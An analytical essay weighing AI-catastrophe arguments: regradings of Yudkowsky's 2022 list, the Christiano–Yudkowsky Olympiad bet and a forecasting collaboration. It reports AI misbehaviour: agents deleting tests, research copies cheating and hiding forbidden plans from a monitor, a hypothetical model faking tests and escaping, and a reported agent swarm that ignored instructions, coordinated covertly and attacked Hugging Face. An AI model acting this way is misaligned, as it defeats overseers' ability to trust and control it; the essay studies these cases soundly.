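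Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages is most trustworthy when every stage is necessary, the forecaster is willing to assign a stage 97% if the earlier stages justify it, and splitting or merging stages hardly changes the result. Carlsmith's argument meets the first condition fairly well, since even critics who think his figures are too low mostly describe scenarios in which powerful AI arrives, does great damage and takes over. The second condition is harder to judge. He gave only one figure above 80%, and he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, which suggests that his original figures were too low by his own standards. Robins's estimate does worse on the third condition, because it depends more on how he arranges and averages his claims than on any verdict he revised.

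Near-certainty of doom needs the same scrutiny. Yudkowsky says he has never reasoned in stages, so his 99.5% estimate has no breakdown to check. To reach it through six necessary steps, he would have to put each at about 99.9%. He could reach the same figure from moderate estimates by counting the steps needed for survival instead. If survival needs five things and each has a 35% chance, the probability of survival is 0.5% and doom is 99.5% likely. But that calculation reaches a confident conclusion by multiplying moderate guesses, as Silver's did, and it depends on the claim that all five things are necessary.

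## Grading the 2022 items against what happened by 2026

Yudkowsky's 43 items are easier to check than his 99.5 percent figure, and by 2026 there were four years of evidence on some of them. In *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, lc reviewed the list against that evidence. lc read the replies from 2022, asked people who knew the field better for comments, and tried to follow the research published since. When an item seemed to imply something about today's models as well as much more powerful ones, lc judged it by how today's models behave.

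lc gave most items a checkmark and some a negative verdict. lc admitted not understanding item 22, on whether intelligence has a simple core, and did not grade the last seven items because they are about a field lc doesn't work in.

Item 4, that the world can't just decide not to build AGI, is "probably wrong" according to lc, who argues that governments could stop the training of leading models for more than two years if they were serious, because it takes far more resources than in 2022 and depends on the cooperation of hundreds of thousands of people. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky had said only that restraint buys time, so a treaty that held for years wouldn't contradict him.

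lc also rejected item 30, that people can't check the plans they would need a powerful AI for. Current AIs are much better than lc at finding security flaws, and can test dozens of possibilities before lc has finished a coffee. Yet lc would understand everything they did if they took the time to explain it. The objection here was that these AIs aren't trying to fool anyone. A commenter thought that people might need months or years to understand a design for nanotechnology, and that an AI which wanted to slip something past them would succeed.

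Overall, lc concluded that Christiano's predictions had held up better over the four years than Yudkowsky's. In answer to item 11, Christiano had described AIs that learn from huge numbers of short, cheap tasks, and lc thinks this is how companies train them in 2026. Some commenters thought lc overstated the contrast. One said that Christiano had also made mistakes, including a lost bet on the Mathematical Olympiad, and reported that Christiano now gave only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff by his own definition. lc softened a sentence that had implied Yudkowsky was surrounded by better forecasters.

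### Item 8: does skill spread?

In item 8, Yudkowsky says that the best methods for solving problems people want an AI to solve "readily generalize" to problems they don't want it to solve. He gives the example that an AI that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. lc wrote that this "just turned out to be wrong", at least in the way that matters. Companies spend billions of dollars on training environments for particular skills, and a model improves much faster at those skills than at anything else. Developers could therefore train a model to catch other models cheating, for example, without making it equally good at manipulating people.

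The commenter Habryka was baffled by this, because companies have put much of that money into software engineering, which he considers one of the skills people should least want an AI to have, since it speeds up AI research. lc replied that Habryka was objecting to what companies choose to train, while Yudkowsky's claim was about what they are able to train.

Habryka then said that Yudkowsky had never denied that an AI can have a narrow skill, as a chess program does. Habryka read item 8 as the claim that an AI capable of something as demanding as alignment research or a pivotal act will also be able to do the things people fear. He added that companies can push one skill only a little ahead of the rest, and that models trained to program well also became good at legal work.

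lc asked why, if that were true, companies wouldn't train only on mathematics, which is cheap, and wait for the model to get better at law. Habryka expected such a model to overfit, learning the quirks of its training problems instead of mathematics. A third commenter mostly sided with lc and said that anyone who wants a model to improve at mathematics today should train it on more mathematics. Habryka replied that he believed this too.

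lc and Habryka agreed on what a developer should do next, and largely on why, but disagreed about whether item 8 was true. lc was grading the word "readily", and the uneven abilities of current models do count against it. Habryka was grading the conclusion that useful and dangerous abilities come together in a sufficiently capable AI, which uneven abilities in weaker models don't refute. lc said it would help to measure what share of the gains from software training carries over to other tasks. lc thought the companies had surely measured this, but they haven't published the figure.

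### Item 12: many small steps or one large one

According to item 12, working at a highly intelligent level is a drastic change from working at a lower one and may bring new problems. lc called this weakly true. Aligning GPT-5.4 is different from aligning GPT-3, but developers only have to get from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, then to GPT-5.5, and they can update their methods each time.

Nobody in the comments disputed that the steps had been small. One commenter thought lc had misread the item, which makes a basic point that later items build on and doesn't claim that the change comes all at once. The commenter doubted that the steps would stay manageable once an AI had both the ability and a reason to work against its developers. They also cited OpenAI's o3, a model with a reputation for lying, as a sign that developers don't handle even the small steps perfectly.

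Another commenter gave the best argument that small steps might not be enough. Suppose danger follows the formula max(0, x), where x is an AI's capability minus the level it would need to get away with a takeover. If x starts at −50 and rises by one a month, danger stays at zero for 50 months and then starts to climb, even though capability never jumps. In the commenter's story, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 seem harmless and GPT-6 seems probably fine. GPT-6.2 then fakes its test results, tampers with later training runs and escapes, though it is only slightly more capable than GPT-6.

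lc's argument therefore shows that developers will face many small changes in capability. It doesn't show that each will be a small change in what the AI has reason to do. On the other hand, the formula assumes that there is such a point and that nothing measurable changes on the way to it. If models first tried small, clumsy deceptions and got caught, developers would have some warning.

### Item 19: the section lc withdrew

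lc had answered item 19, on whether training can aim an AI's goals at the world and not just at its inputs and rewards, with a conversation in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, seemed to care about the real thing. A critic objected that nobody can tell from a conversation whether the preference is really about the world. The critic added that the models' habit of making work look successful when it isn't is evidence for Yudkowsky.

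lc denied having misunderstood the item but decided to remove the section, which lc admitted was attacking a straw man. A vaguer complaint remained. lc could imagine someone watching Claude build a Dyson sphere (a structure around a star that collects its energy) and still asking whether it was only optimising its sensory data.

A different commenter argued against item 19 on the grounds that current models, when asked to make a program pass its tests, delete the tests less often than earlier models did, so developers evidently have some way to move an AI's preferences towards the real result. The critic replied with two weaker claims, that nobody knows what preferences current models have and that nobody can reliably choose which ones go in. The commenter called both reasonable, said "I don't disagree", and pointed out that they were Yudkowsky's items 25 and 17. On the commenter's reading,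 item 19 makes the further claim that it is especially difficult to direct an AI's preferences at the world rather than at sense data, and this claim is false.

By this point the two agreed on nearly everything except which item their agreement belonged under. A count of verdicts would still record one "agree" and one "disagree". The disagreement also matters less than it seems to, because someone can think Yudkowsky is wrong about sense data and be no more hopeful about survival. The commenter who rejected item 19, for example, joked that the AI that made them extinct would fill the universe with real "molecular squiggles", not the appearance of them.

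### Items about a threshold that nobody has reached

Many of the hardest items to grade, such as 3, 10, 13 and 14, concern AIs capable enough to defeat the people running them. Yudkowsky says in item 13 that many problems won't appear naturally below that level of capability. His view and Christiano's therefore predict well-behaved models in 2026 equally well, so seeing such models shouldn't make anyone favour either view.

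Smooth progress is still some evidence against Yudkowsky, because he wrote in item 15 that fast capability gains "seem likely". He gave no date, and lc could say only that such gains "have not arrived yet". How much their absence counts against him depends on how likely he thought they were by 2026. Suppose, with invented numbers, that his view implied a 30% chance of a sharp jump by then and Christiano's implied 5%. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now put 42% on Yudkowsky's and 58% on Christiano's, a real shift but much too small to settle the matter.

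Nobody can replace the invented numbers with real ones, because people disagree about what Yudkowsky predicted. One commenter had read MIRI as predicting an AI that would improve itself within days or months, before anything comparable existed. The commenter found this completely implausible around 2018 and said that deferring to MIRI would have led to bad predictions. People now say it was only a possibility MIRI hadn't ruled out. Another commenter cited a 2008 paper by Yudkowsky that took no position on speed and argued for preparing for the fastest plausible case. If that was his view all along, he hasn't been refuted, but he gets little credit for predicting what has happened since.

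lc knows Yudkowsky's usual defence, which is that someone can know where a rocket will land without being able to predict its path. lc's answer is that other people did predict the path fairly well, and that they disagree with Yudkowsky about the landing. This is a sensible reason for an outsider to trust those people more. It is an argument about forecasters, though, and it leaves items 13 and 14 as open as they were.

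Not all the evidence from weaker models favours the optimists. A commenter argued that Anthropic, in its own reports, expresses less and less confidence that its models are aligned. Its tests rely partly on models being unable to hide misalignment, which becomes a weaker assumption as the models improve. lc hadn't read those reports, but replied that this seemed very possible.

### A second regrading

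*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) also uses the list as a baseline. Its author, Roger, has followed the subject since 2009 and treats the list as a record of what most of the field, including himself, believed in mid-2022. He says he isn't describing Yudkowsky's present views. He asks which of the worries still apply if superintelligence turns out to be a large language model, or at least can consult one. He thinks most of them do, but enough have disappeared or shrunk that his estimate of the chance of doom is now at most half what it was.

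| Item | lc | *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* |
|---|---|---|
| 3. One critical try | Clearly true | Changed: a model might behave well 99% of the time, so the result isn't simply pass or fail |
| 16. Training doesn't instil the goal it rewards | True, but models don't seem to learn a loss function at all | Reduced, because most training now uses text instead of hand-written formulas |
| 19. Goals about the world | Withdrew the objection | Mostly doesn't apply to language models |
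| 23. Corrigibility is unnatural | Conflicted, since current agents accept new instructions | Nearly reversed: language models are too easy to control |
| 25. Nobody knows what goes on inside | People know a little more | "Functionally nearly gone" |

Roger is probably right about item 23 for today's models. A user can change a model's personality with one sentence, which is a problem because criminals can too. He is less convincing on item 19. He argues that a language model knows what a diamond is, so someone who wants diamonds can ask for them, and the model will check which grade they prefer. But Yudkowsky's item is about what an AI wants, and knowing what a diamond is doesn't determine that. Roger makes this distinction himself when he discusses human values, saying that any language model understands that people don't want to die and that the danger is a model that doesn't care.

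Roger's verdict on item 25 is also too generous. He relies heavily on models' written reasoning, citing a study in which a monitor that read only a model's actions caught 60% of its cheating, while one that read its reasoning caught 95%. He adds that most models confess about half the time when simply asked whether they have done anything wrong, and that training makes them confess more. These methods are useful, but the model writes both its reasoning and its confessions, and Yudkowsky warns in item 31 that an AI may choose its visible outputs to deceive. Roger's other main example, the activation oracle, does examine the model's internals. It lets a researcher pick a point in the model's processing and ask in plain English what the model was thinking there. He describes it as a tool for interrogation, not monitoring, so someone must first be suspicious and ask the right question.

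MIRI has answered bolder claims than Roger's. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page of the 2025 book's online supplement, reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the British Parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of understanding what goes on inside AIs. Neel Nanda, who runs the Google DeepMind team that studies the inside of models, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. According to Roger, Nanda argued in 2025 that such research was unlikely to be a highly reliable solution to alignment by itself.

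Roger crosses out some items but still isn't confident of success. He asked several AI models for rough estimates of how much work various engineering problems had taken. The estimates were about 15,000 to 30,000 person-years for making steam engines safe and 3.5 million for rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme. AI safety has had between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years. He expects alignment to be harder than steam engines and easier than Apollo, guesses that researchers are 10% to 20% done, and thinks they will very likely not finish in time.

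### Yudkowsky's bet against interpretability

lc was sure that Yudkowsky had named somewhere a level of understanding that researchers would never reach, and would have preferred to grade that prediction instead of item 25. A commenter suggested one from September 2022, a market that Yudkowsky had opened on the prediction site Manifold. *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency* asks whether anyone will find a useful pattern inside a large language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. Yudkowsky decides the answer himself. He bet on "no" at first, then sold his shares to avoid a conflict of interest.

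Yudkowsky explained the condition with an example from a paper. Researchers had found where a model stored the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France, and changed it so that the model placed the tower in Rome. That wouldn't count, because programmers could already represent such facts in 2006. Finding a map of the world inside the model wouldn't count either. When a trader asked what would count, he gave the example of understanding how a model can talk like a person, which no earlier program could do.

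The market's probability was 26% after 789 people had traded and 11% after 802 had. The market closes at the end of 2026, and traders seem to expect Yudkowsky to win.

A "no" would only weakly support item 25, though. It could mean that researchers failed to understand the models or, as one trader suggested, that they understood them and found only familiar parts in new combinations. The market also doesn't test what matters most for safety. In item 25, Yudkowsky wants to know whether an AI "was planning how to kill us or not". Cognitive scientists already knew about plans and lies in 2006, so researchers could presumably build a perfect lie detector for AI and still not meet the market's terms.

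### Can AI help with alignment first?

lc thought that events were bearing out Christiano's prediction that AIs would help with alignment research before they became catastrophically dangerous, while Habryka answered that models were still bad at the conceptual work that matters. Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published a direct test of part of it. Two of the three are affiliated with Anthropic, whose models did the research.

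The experimenters chose ten known faults, such as deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The copies read earlier research, proposed ways of retraining a small model, tried them in runs of about 30 minutes and shared the results. Their score came from three to five public tests. The experimenters withheld another test from the AIs to check whether the small model had really changed or had only learned to do well on the tests it was trained for.

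On all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's result on the hidden test, and the gains held up on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the AI's score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have been lucky.

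In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This resembles the ladder MacAskill described, in which each AI helps align the next.

The results are good evidence that AI can already do some useful alignment work. But researchers had already identified the faults, and a test could show at once whether a fix had worked, neither of which is true of Yudkowsky's hard cases. Chen and colleagues say their results may not carry over to problems that people find hard to judge, and that AIs have nothing to work towards when a fault is too new or rare for anyone to have written a test. They also worry that alignment could improve more slowly than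 capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Kosoy had raised much the same doubt about Christiano's disagreement 7.

Even the successes depended on good tests, and the benefit didn't generalise when the AIs had only one test to improve on. This result fits items 10 to 15 fairly well, since a developer can't write varied tests for a situation that arises only when an AI is able to take over.

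A monitor also confirmed that the AIs doing the research cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these were harmless, such as resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight an AI tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the team reported came from cheating. The team warns that its AIs weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence about AIs that are.

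### Item 35 and the attack on Hugging Face

The reviewer in that study was another copy of Opus 4.8, so the study is relevant to item 35, on setting AIs to police one another. The reviewer rejected other copies' work, which shows that identical AIs don't automatically cover for each other. The results wouldn't include deals that went unnoticed.

An incident in July 2026 was less reassuring. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that agents supposed to be isolated had been communicating through an unauthorised message board, and that hundreds of them joined the attack.

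The incident doesn't confirm item 35. The agents cooperated by sending messages, not by verifying each other's code, which Yudkowsky says takes more than human-level intelligence. Also, nobody had set AIs with rival goals to check one another. But the incident does weaken Christiano's reply that secret deals would be risky for early AIs, because these agents cooperated on a large scale without any way to guarantee promises.

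It also weakens Roger's revision of item 3. He hopes that if only one in a thousand copies of a superintelligence misbehaves, society could treat it as a problem for law enforcement. That works if the bad copies act alone, but a low average rate offers much less protection if whatever makes one copy misbehave affects many at once, or if one can recruit others.

The Hugging Face attack changed the mind of at least one reader of Yudkowsky's list. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026) is by an employee of an AI safety organisation who read the list in 2022 and found it intellectually convincing, but "it didn't feel that real". The employee later put the chance of doom at 5% to 15%, was underwhelmed by the 2025 book, and thought it ridiculous that an AI might decide to escape during a laboratory test. After the attack, the employee saw a serious loss of control as the default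 outcome unless society responds, but still thought society probably would.

The author had already found the list convincing, and none of this came from judging an item differently. They also say their opinions follow their gut more than their reasoning. Still, they had dismissed a particular kind of event as absurd and then saw something close to it happen, which is a good reason to change an estimate.

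The attack also bears on lc's verdicts, which lc wrote three months earlier. On item 23, lc had been impressed that current agents follow new instructions without resisting. The forum author was especially struck by an agent in the swarm that talked itself out of following an explicit instruction not to cheat or use the internet. An AI that ignores an instruction in order to finish its task wouldn't necessarily resist being shut down, but lc's favourable evidence was also about following instructions, not about shutdown.

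## Dialogues, bets and forecasting studies as ways to settle the disagreement

Point-by-point verdicts on a list are crude, and the list's author can't interrupt a critic who has misread it, so the format might be why people still disagree. Before the 2022 list appeared, Yudkowsky and Christiano had already tried a long conversation and a bet. In 2023, forecasting researchers tried a third method, paying people with opposite views to work on the question together for two months.

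### Typed conversations in 2021

In October and November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued by text chat as part of the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations, with Rohin Shah, Richard Ngo and others joining in. Each could ask what the other meant and often got an answer within minutes.

Yudkowsky opened one session by citing EfficientZero, a new AI that had reportedly learned Atari video games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. If the report was right, he thought, it was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" that progress is gradual. By one estimate, DeepMind's earlier system, MuZero, would have needed about four times as many frames.

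Christiano replied that a small academic group, not DeepMind, had held the previous record. Few people worked on this benchmark, and he guessed that results had already improved by factors of about four and two in the preceding years. He thought a jump like this had at least a 10% chance. He said Yudkowsky couldn't gain much by citing such cases unless Yudkowsky had given them a higher probability without predicting the uneventful 90% of cases less well.

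This is a fair way to score forecasts, but it left Yudkowsky with few claims to test. He complained that whenever he proposed a test, Christiano told him present conditions were too different from the ones Christiano's view was about. Yudkowsky admitted to a similar problem, since he thinks the future is mostly unpredictable, with rare exceptions. Christiano thought the situation wasn't symmetrical, because he was willing to bet on any event Yudkowsky named and expected to win more often.

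They did find one crux. Christiano agreed that his view depends on the most powerful AI coming out of a crowded field, where many people are already spending a lot of money. Yudkowsky thought it might come from a neglected area, as EfficientZero had. In a crowded field, several developers would probably have systems nearly as good as the first dangerous one, and people could learn from those. If the breakthrough came from a neglected area, watching the leading commercial systems would give little warning. Christiano said it would seriously challenge his view if a clever insight in an uncrowded field led to large, valuable applications of AI. He would have been really surprised, for example, if EfficientZero's Atari work had turned out to be crucial to robotics.

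Ordinary forecasts were less useful because Christiano and Yudkowsky kept agreeing. Christiano expected that by 2024 a machine could translate a conversation about as well as a good bilingual speaker typing at full speed. Yudkowsky asked whether this would be profitable, and they agreed about that too.

Yudkowsky then suggested arguing about the past, where people can at least check the facts. He compared general intelligence to a product that isn't worth much until there is a lot of it. An investor who wanted fast animals would have backed cheetahs and ignored humans until very late, and investors who want profitable robots might ignore AGI in the same way. Christiano granted that humanity's complete victory over other species looks more like Yudkowsky's picture of AI than his own. But he pointed out that humans could breed better animals long before they could build a car, and asked why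 early general AI wouldn't already help the people designing robots. They spent much of this exchange working out what each part of the analogy stood for.

By then Christiano had "mostly given up" on getting Yudkowsky to reason from his model, and said he would prefer to make predictions.

### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found one prediction on which they clearly differed, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano set out the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky would win if, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's contest could earn a gold medal under the usual time limits. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Christiano gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem.

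The stake was reputation, which Christiano measured in bits. Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability Christiano had, so he would earn one bit if it happened. That would move a reader who had trusted both men equally to odds of 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour. If it didn't happen, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% probability for that outcome wasn't much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%.

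In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had performed at gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. The model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, according to OpenAI's Alexander Wei, quoted in Willison (2025), *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*.

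The bet was specific, but its deadline was still ambiguous. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, which is easier to satisfy than having the AI built before the contest. On the prediction market that tracked the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he hoped everyone would use the stricter wording. The market later resolved to "yes", and a commenter reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

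Christiano had said in advance that losing the bet might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard (roughly, fast) takeoff from 30% to 50%. The second change would be a large concession on the subject he and Yudkowsky had argued about longest. He also listed limits on what the bet could test. Few people had been working on automated proof, so the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, and he had never worked on it himself. He had looked for better questions, but he and Yudkowsky found no other clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days".

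Yudkowsky suggested some events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly collect any winnings until the end of the world was close.

Commenters weren't sure how much credit to award. One would have moved from even odds only to about 1.05 to 1, because neither man had spent much effort on the question. Christiano broadly accepted this and moved the 2-to-1 rule to a footnote. Another commenter took Yudkowsky's side of the bet for different reasons. Christiano replied that most people working in deep learning probably would too, and would go higher than 16%, though he guessed that most AI academics would side with him. If he was right about people in deep learning, the result favours them at least as much as it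 favours Yudkowsky.

The timing of the AI's win supported Yudkowsky, but the method looked more like what Christiano expects. Christiano had expected that a win would suggest engineering effort matters more than the steady scaling of machine learning. But Wei said the model hadn't relied on a narrow method designed for the task. It came from a large company's work on language models, the kind of crowded field where Christiano expects progress to happen. After the bet was over, one reader wrote that they had "lost track" of the models of the world behind the disagreement.

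### Eight weeks of adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much more systematic attempt in April and May 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The institute recruited 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on a forum, and every two weeks each had a call with a member of the other group in which the two had to summarise each other's views.

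All 22 forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left most people alive wouldn't count.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
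| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Even this small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six of the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of those six cited how governments and the public were responding to AI, just after GPT-4 came out. Another had moved some probability from extinction to takeover.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well, since each group could summarise most of the other's best arguments. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary of the case for concern left out the first claim on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' own list began with the claim that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Soares and Carlsmith had likewise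 disagreed about which outcome to treat as the one with many requirements.

### How the study measures a crux

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the best of them, nearly all of which would be resolved by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues then measured how much the answer to each one could be expected to change someone's estimate. This measure accounts for how likely each answer is, so a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen scores badly.

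In one of their examples, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. She will raise her estimate to 28% if one does and lower it to 15.7% if none does. Her average future estimate is still 20%, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%. If she expected her estimate to rise, she should have raised it already. The measure therefore has to count how far her estimate moves in either direction.

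For a move from an old estimate p to a new one q, the distance that reproduces the study's figures is

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

With logarithms to base 10, Alice's distance is 0.0080 if the answer is yes and 0.0027 if it is no. The question's "value of information" is the average of these, weighted by 35% and 65%, which is 0.0045. Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would have a value of 0.217 for her, so this question has about 2% of that value, which is typical of the concerned group's better cruxes. When the researchers picked each person's best question, the median was 5% of the value of learning the outcome for the concerned and almost 10% for the sceptics.

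Here are the median estimates of catastrophe for six of the questions.

| By 2030 | Concerned: if yes / if no | Sceptical: if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster's estimate of extinction reaches 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
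| Experts agree on a solution to alignment in principle | 2% / 23.8% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Most sceptics wouldn't change their estimates at all if three of the five researchers in the second row, who include Christiano, Soares and Shah, halved theirs. One sceptic said that the researchers seem to think very differently from him, so a change in their views might not be a reason to change his own.

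### The best question closes a twentieth of the gap

A question can be informative to two people and still move their views further apart, so Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much each answer would narrow or widen the gap. The METR question in the first row did best on this measure. The calculation below is for a typical pair, whom the study calls Blake and Yael.

Blake, a sceptic, starts at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR finds the dangerous abilities, Yael goes up to 30.5% and Blake barely moves, so the gap widens to about 30 points. If it doesn't, Yael comes down to 19.4% and the gap shrinks to about 19. Combining their forecasts gives a 22% chance of a "yes", and the study puts the expected gap at 21.48 points, a reduction of about 5%. (A plain average of the two gaps gives 21.7. The study measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which probably accounts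 for the difference.)

The two sides therefore converge only if nothing alarming happens. If METR did report such abilities, both sides would be more worried and further apart, at least in percentage points. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, which makes a "yes" easier to imagine than it was in 2023, though it isn't the finding needed to resolve the question.

The starting estimates made some of the disappointment predictable. A sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of reaching 1%, since a larger chance would already put the estimate above 0.1%. Likewise, Yudkowsky, at 99.5%, can't consistently expect more than a 5% chance of coming down to 90%. Anyone with an estimate that extreme should expect most evidence to change it little, however well designed the test is.

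Participants also disagreed about what the same event would mean. They considered a year of global economic growth above 15% before 2070, which the median concerned participant thought 43% likely and the median sceptic 2%. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw it as evidence that people could control powerful AI and others as a sign that dangerous AI was close, so finding out whether it happens would not resolve their disagreement about what it means.

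The two groups were closer about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The concerned put the chance of a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including halving the population or making most lives miserable, at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. But the concerned expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Someone who thinks humanity has four centuries to prepare can accept much of Yudkowsky's list and still think a catastrophe this century is very unlikely.

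More recent figures don't suggest that superforecasters have changed their estimates much. In the institute's 2022 tournament, their median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13%. In its survey of May and June 2026, which Robins used for his own estimate, the median was 2.4% for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The panels and the wording may differ. The Olympiad result came between the two surveys, and in 2022 superforecasters had expected it in 2035 and experts in 2030. Both forecasts were too late, the superforecasters' by twice as many years, but this doesn't seem to have changed the superforecasters' view of the larger risk.

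### Rogue AI and other dangers

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), offers another explanation of why informed people disagree. He thinks they sincerely hold different assumptions. In particular, many people find it implausible that an AI would turn on humanity and, in his view, mistakenly conclude that AI poses no existential risk. He rejects the popular theory that each side is serving its own interests, because many worried researchers have given up fortunes to work on safety and the sceptics want to stay alive as much as anyone.

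He considers a rogue AI only one example of the danger. A superintelligence would make it far easier to discover what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap technology that could kill most people. A doomsday cult could ask it for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. Training the AI to refuse doesn't solve this, because somebody else will build one that doesn't refuse, or remove the safeguards from an existing one. He thinks the best reply is that institutions will adapt as smaller problems appear, as they usually have, but he doubts that they can keep up if capabilities improve suddenly.

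The forecasting study partly supports him. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that an AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%. For people deliberately using AI to cause extinction, the figures were 0.5% and 0.03%, a factor of about 17. The disagreement is indeed concentrated on rogue AI. The fifth question in the table is also close to Nielsen's recipe for ruin. It was the second most informative question for the sceptics, but it made no difference to the median concerned participant.

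But the sceptics considered misuse separately and still gave it only 0.03%, so they hadn't overlooked it by focusing on robots rebelling. Many of them thought that killing everyone is very hard. Rosenberg and colleagues are also less ready than Nielsen to rule out other influences, such as motivated reasoning and worldviews that people find hard to put into words.

Commenters on the study disagreed about the sceptics' distrust of long theoretical arguments. One suggested that the concerned group relies on such arguments only because it is predicting something without precedent, while a sceptic can point out that it has never happened. Another replied that this doesn't make the arguments more reliable, and that if a long argument can't persuade a group of people chosen for their good predictions, that is a strong sign the argument isn't good enough.

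### Which obstacles come from the list format

Some of the trouble does come from lists. Marking an item "agree" doesn't show what difference it makes. The study's paired forecasts do show this, so they supply much of what the DeepMind team wanted from a second score. Misreadings also last longer in writing. Christiano could correct Yudkowsky about the previous Atari record the next morning, but Christiano's own misreading of item 13 stood for four years. Whoever writes a list also chooses its questions. Yudkowsky's 43 items are almost all about AIs with goals of their own, so a critic could reject most of them without considering Nielsen's cult scenario.

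The study also doesn't show how the claims are linked. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how people would react if several alarming things happened together, so readers can't add up the effects of the cruxes. The DeepMind team's sorted verdicts have a similar problem, because readers can't reconstruct a chain of reasoning from them.

The deeper obstacles appeared in every format. Christiano and Yudkowsky, talking directly, found almost nothing to bet on that would resolve in time, and the forecasters found no early question that would close much of their gap. People drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence, such as an Atari score or an economic boom, and gave most weight to the judgment of people who already agreed with them. Better formats would clear up a lot of confusion, but they probably wouldn't bring the estimates close together.

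However, the forecasting study is weaker evidence about Yudkowsky than about the sceptics. Its concerned group started with an estimate of 25%, close to Christiano's, and nobody in the group finished above 55%. So the study tested whether people like Christiano could agree with people who think the risk is tiny. A collaboration between people near 20% and people near 99% would need different cruxes, because both would already accept most of what the sceptics doubted.
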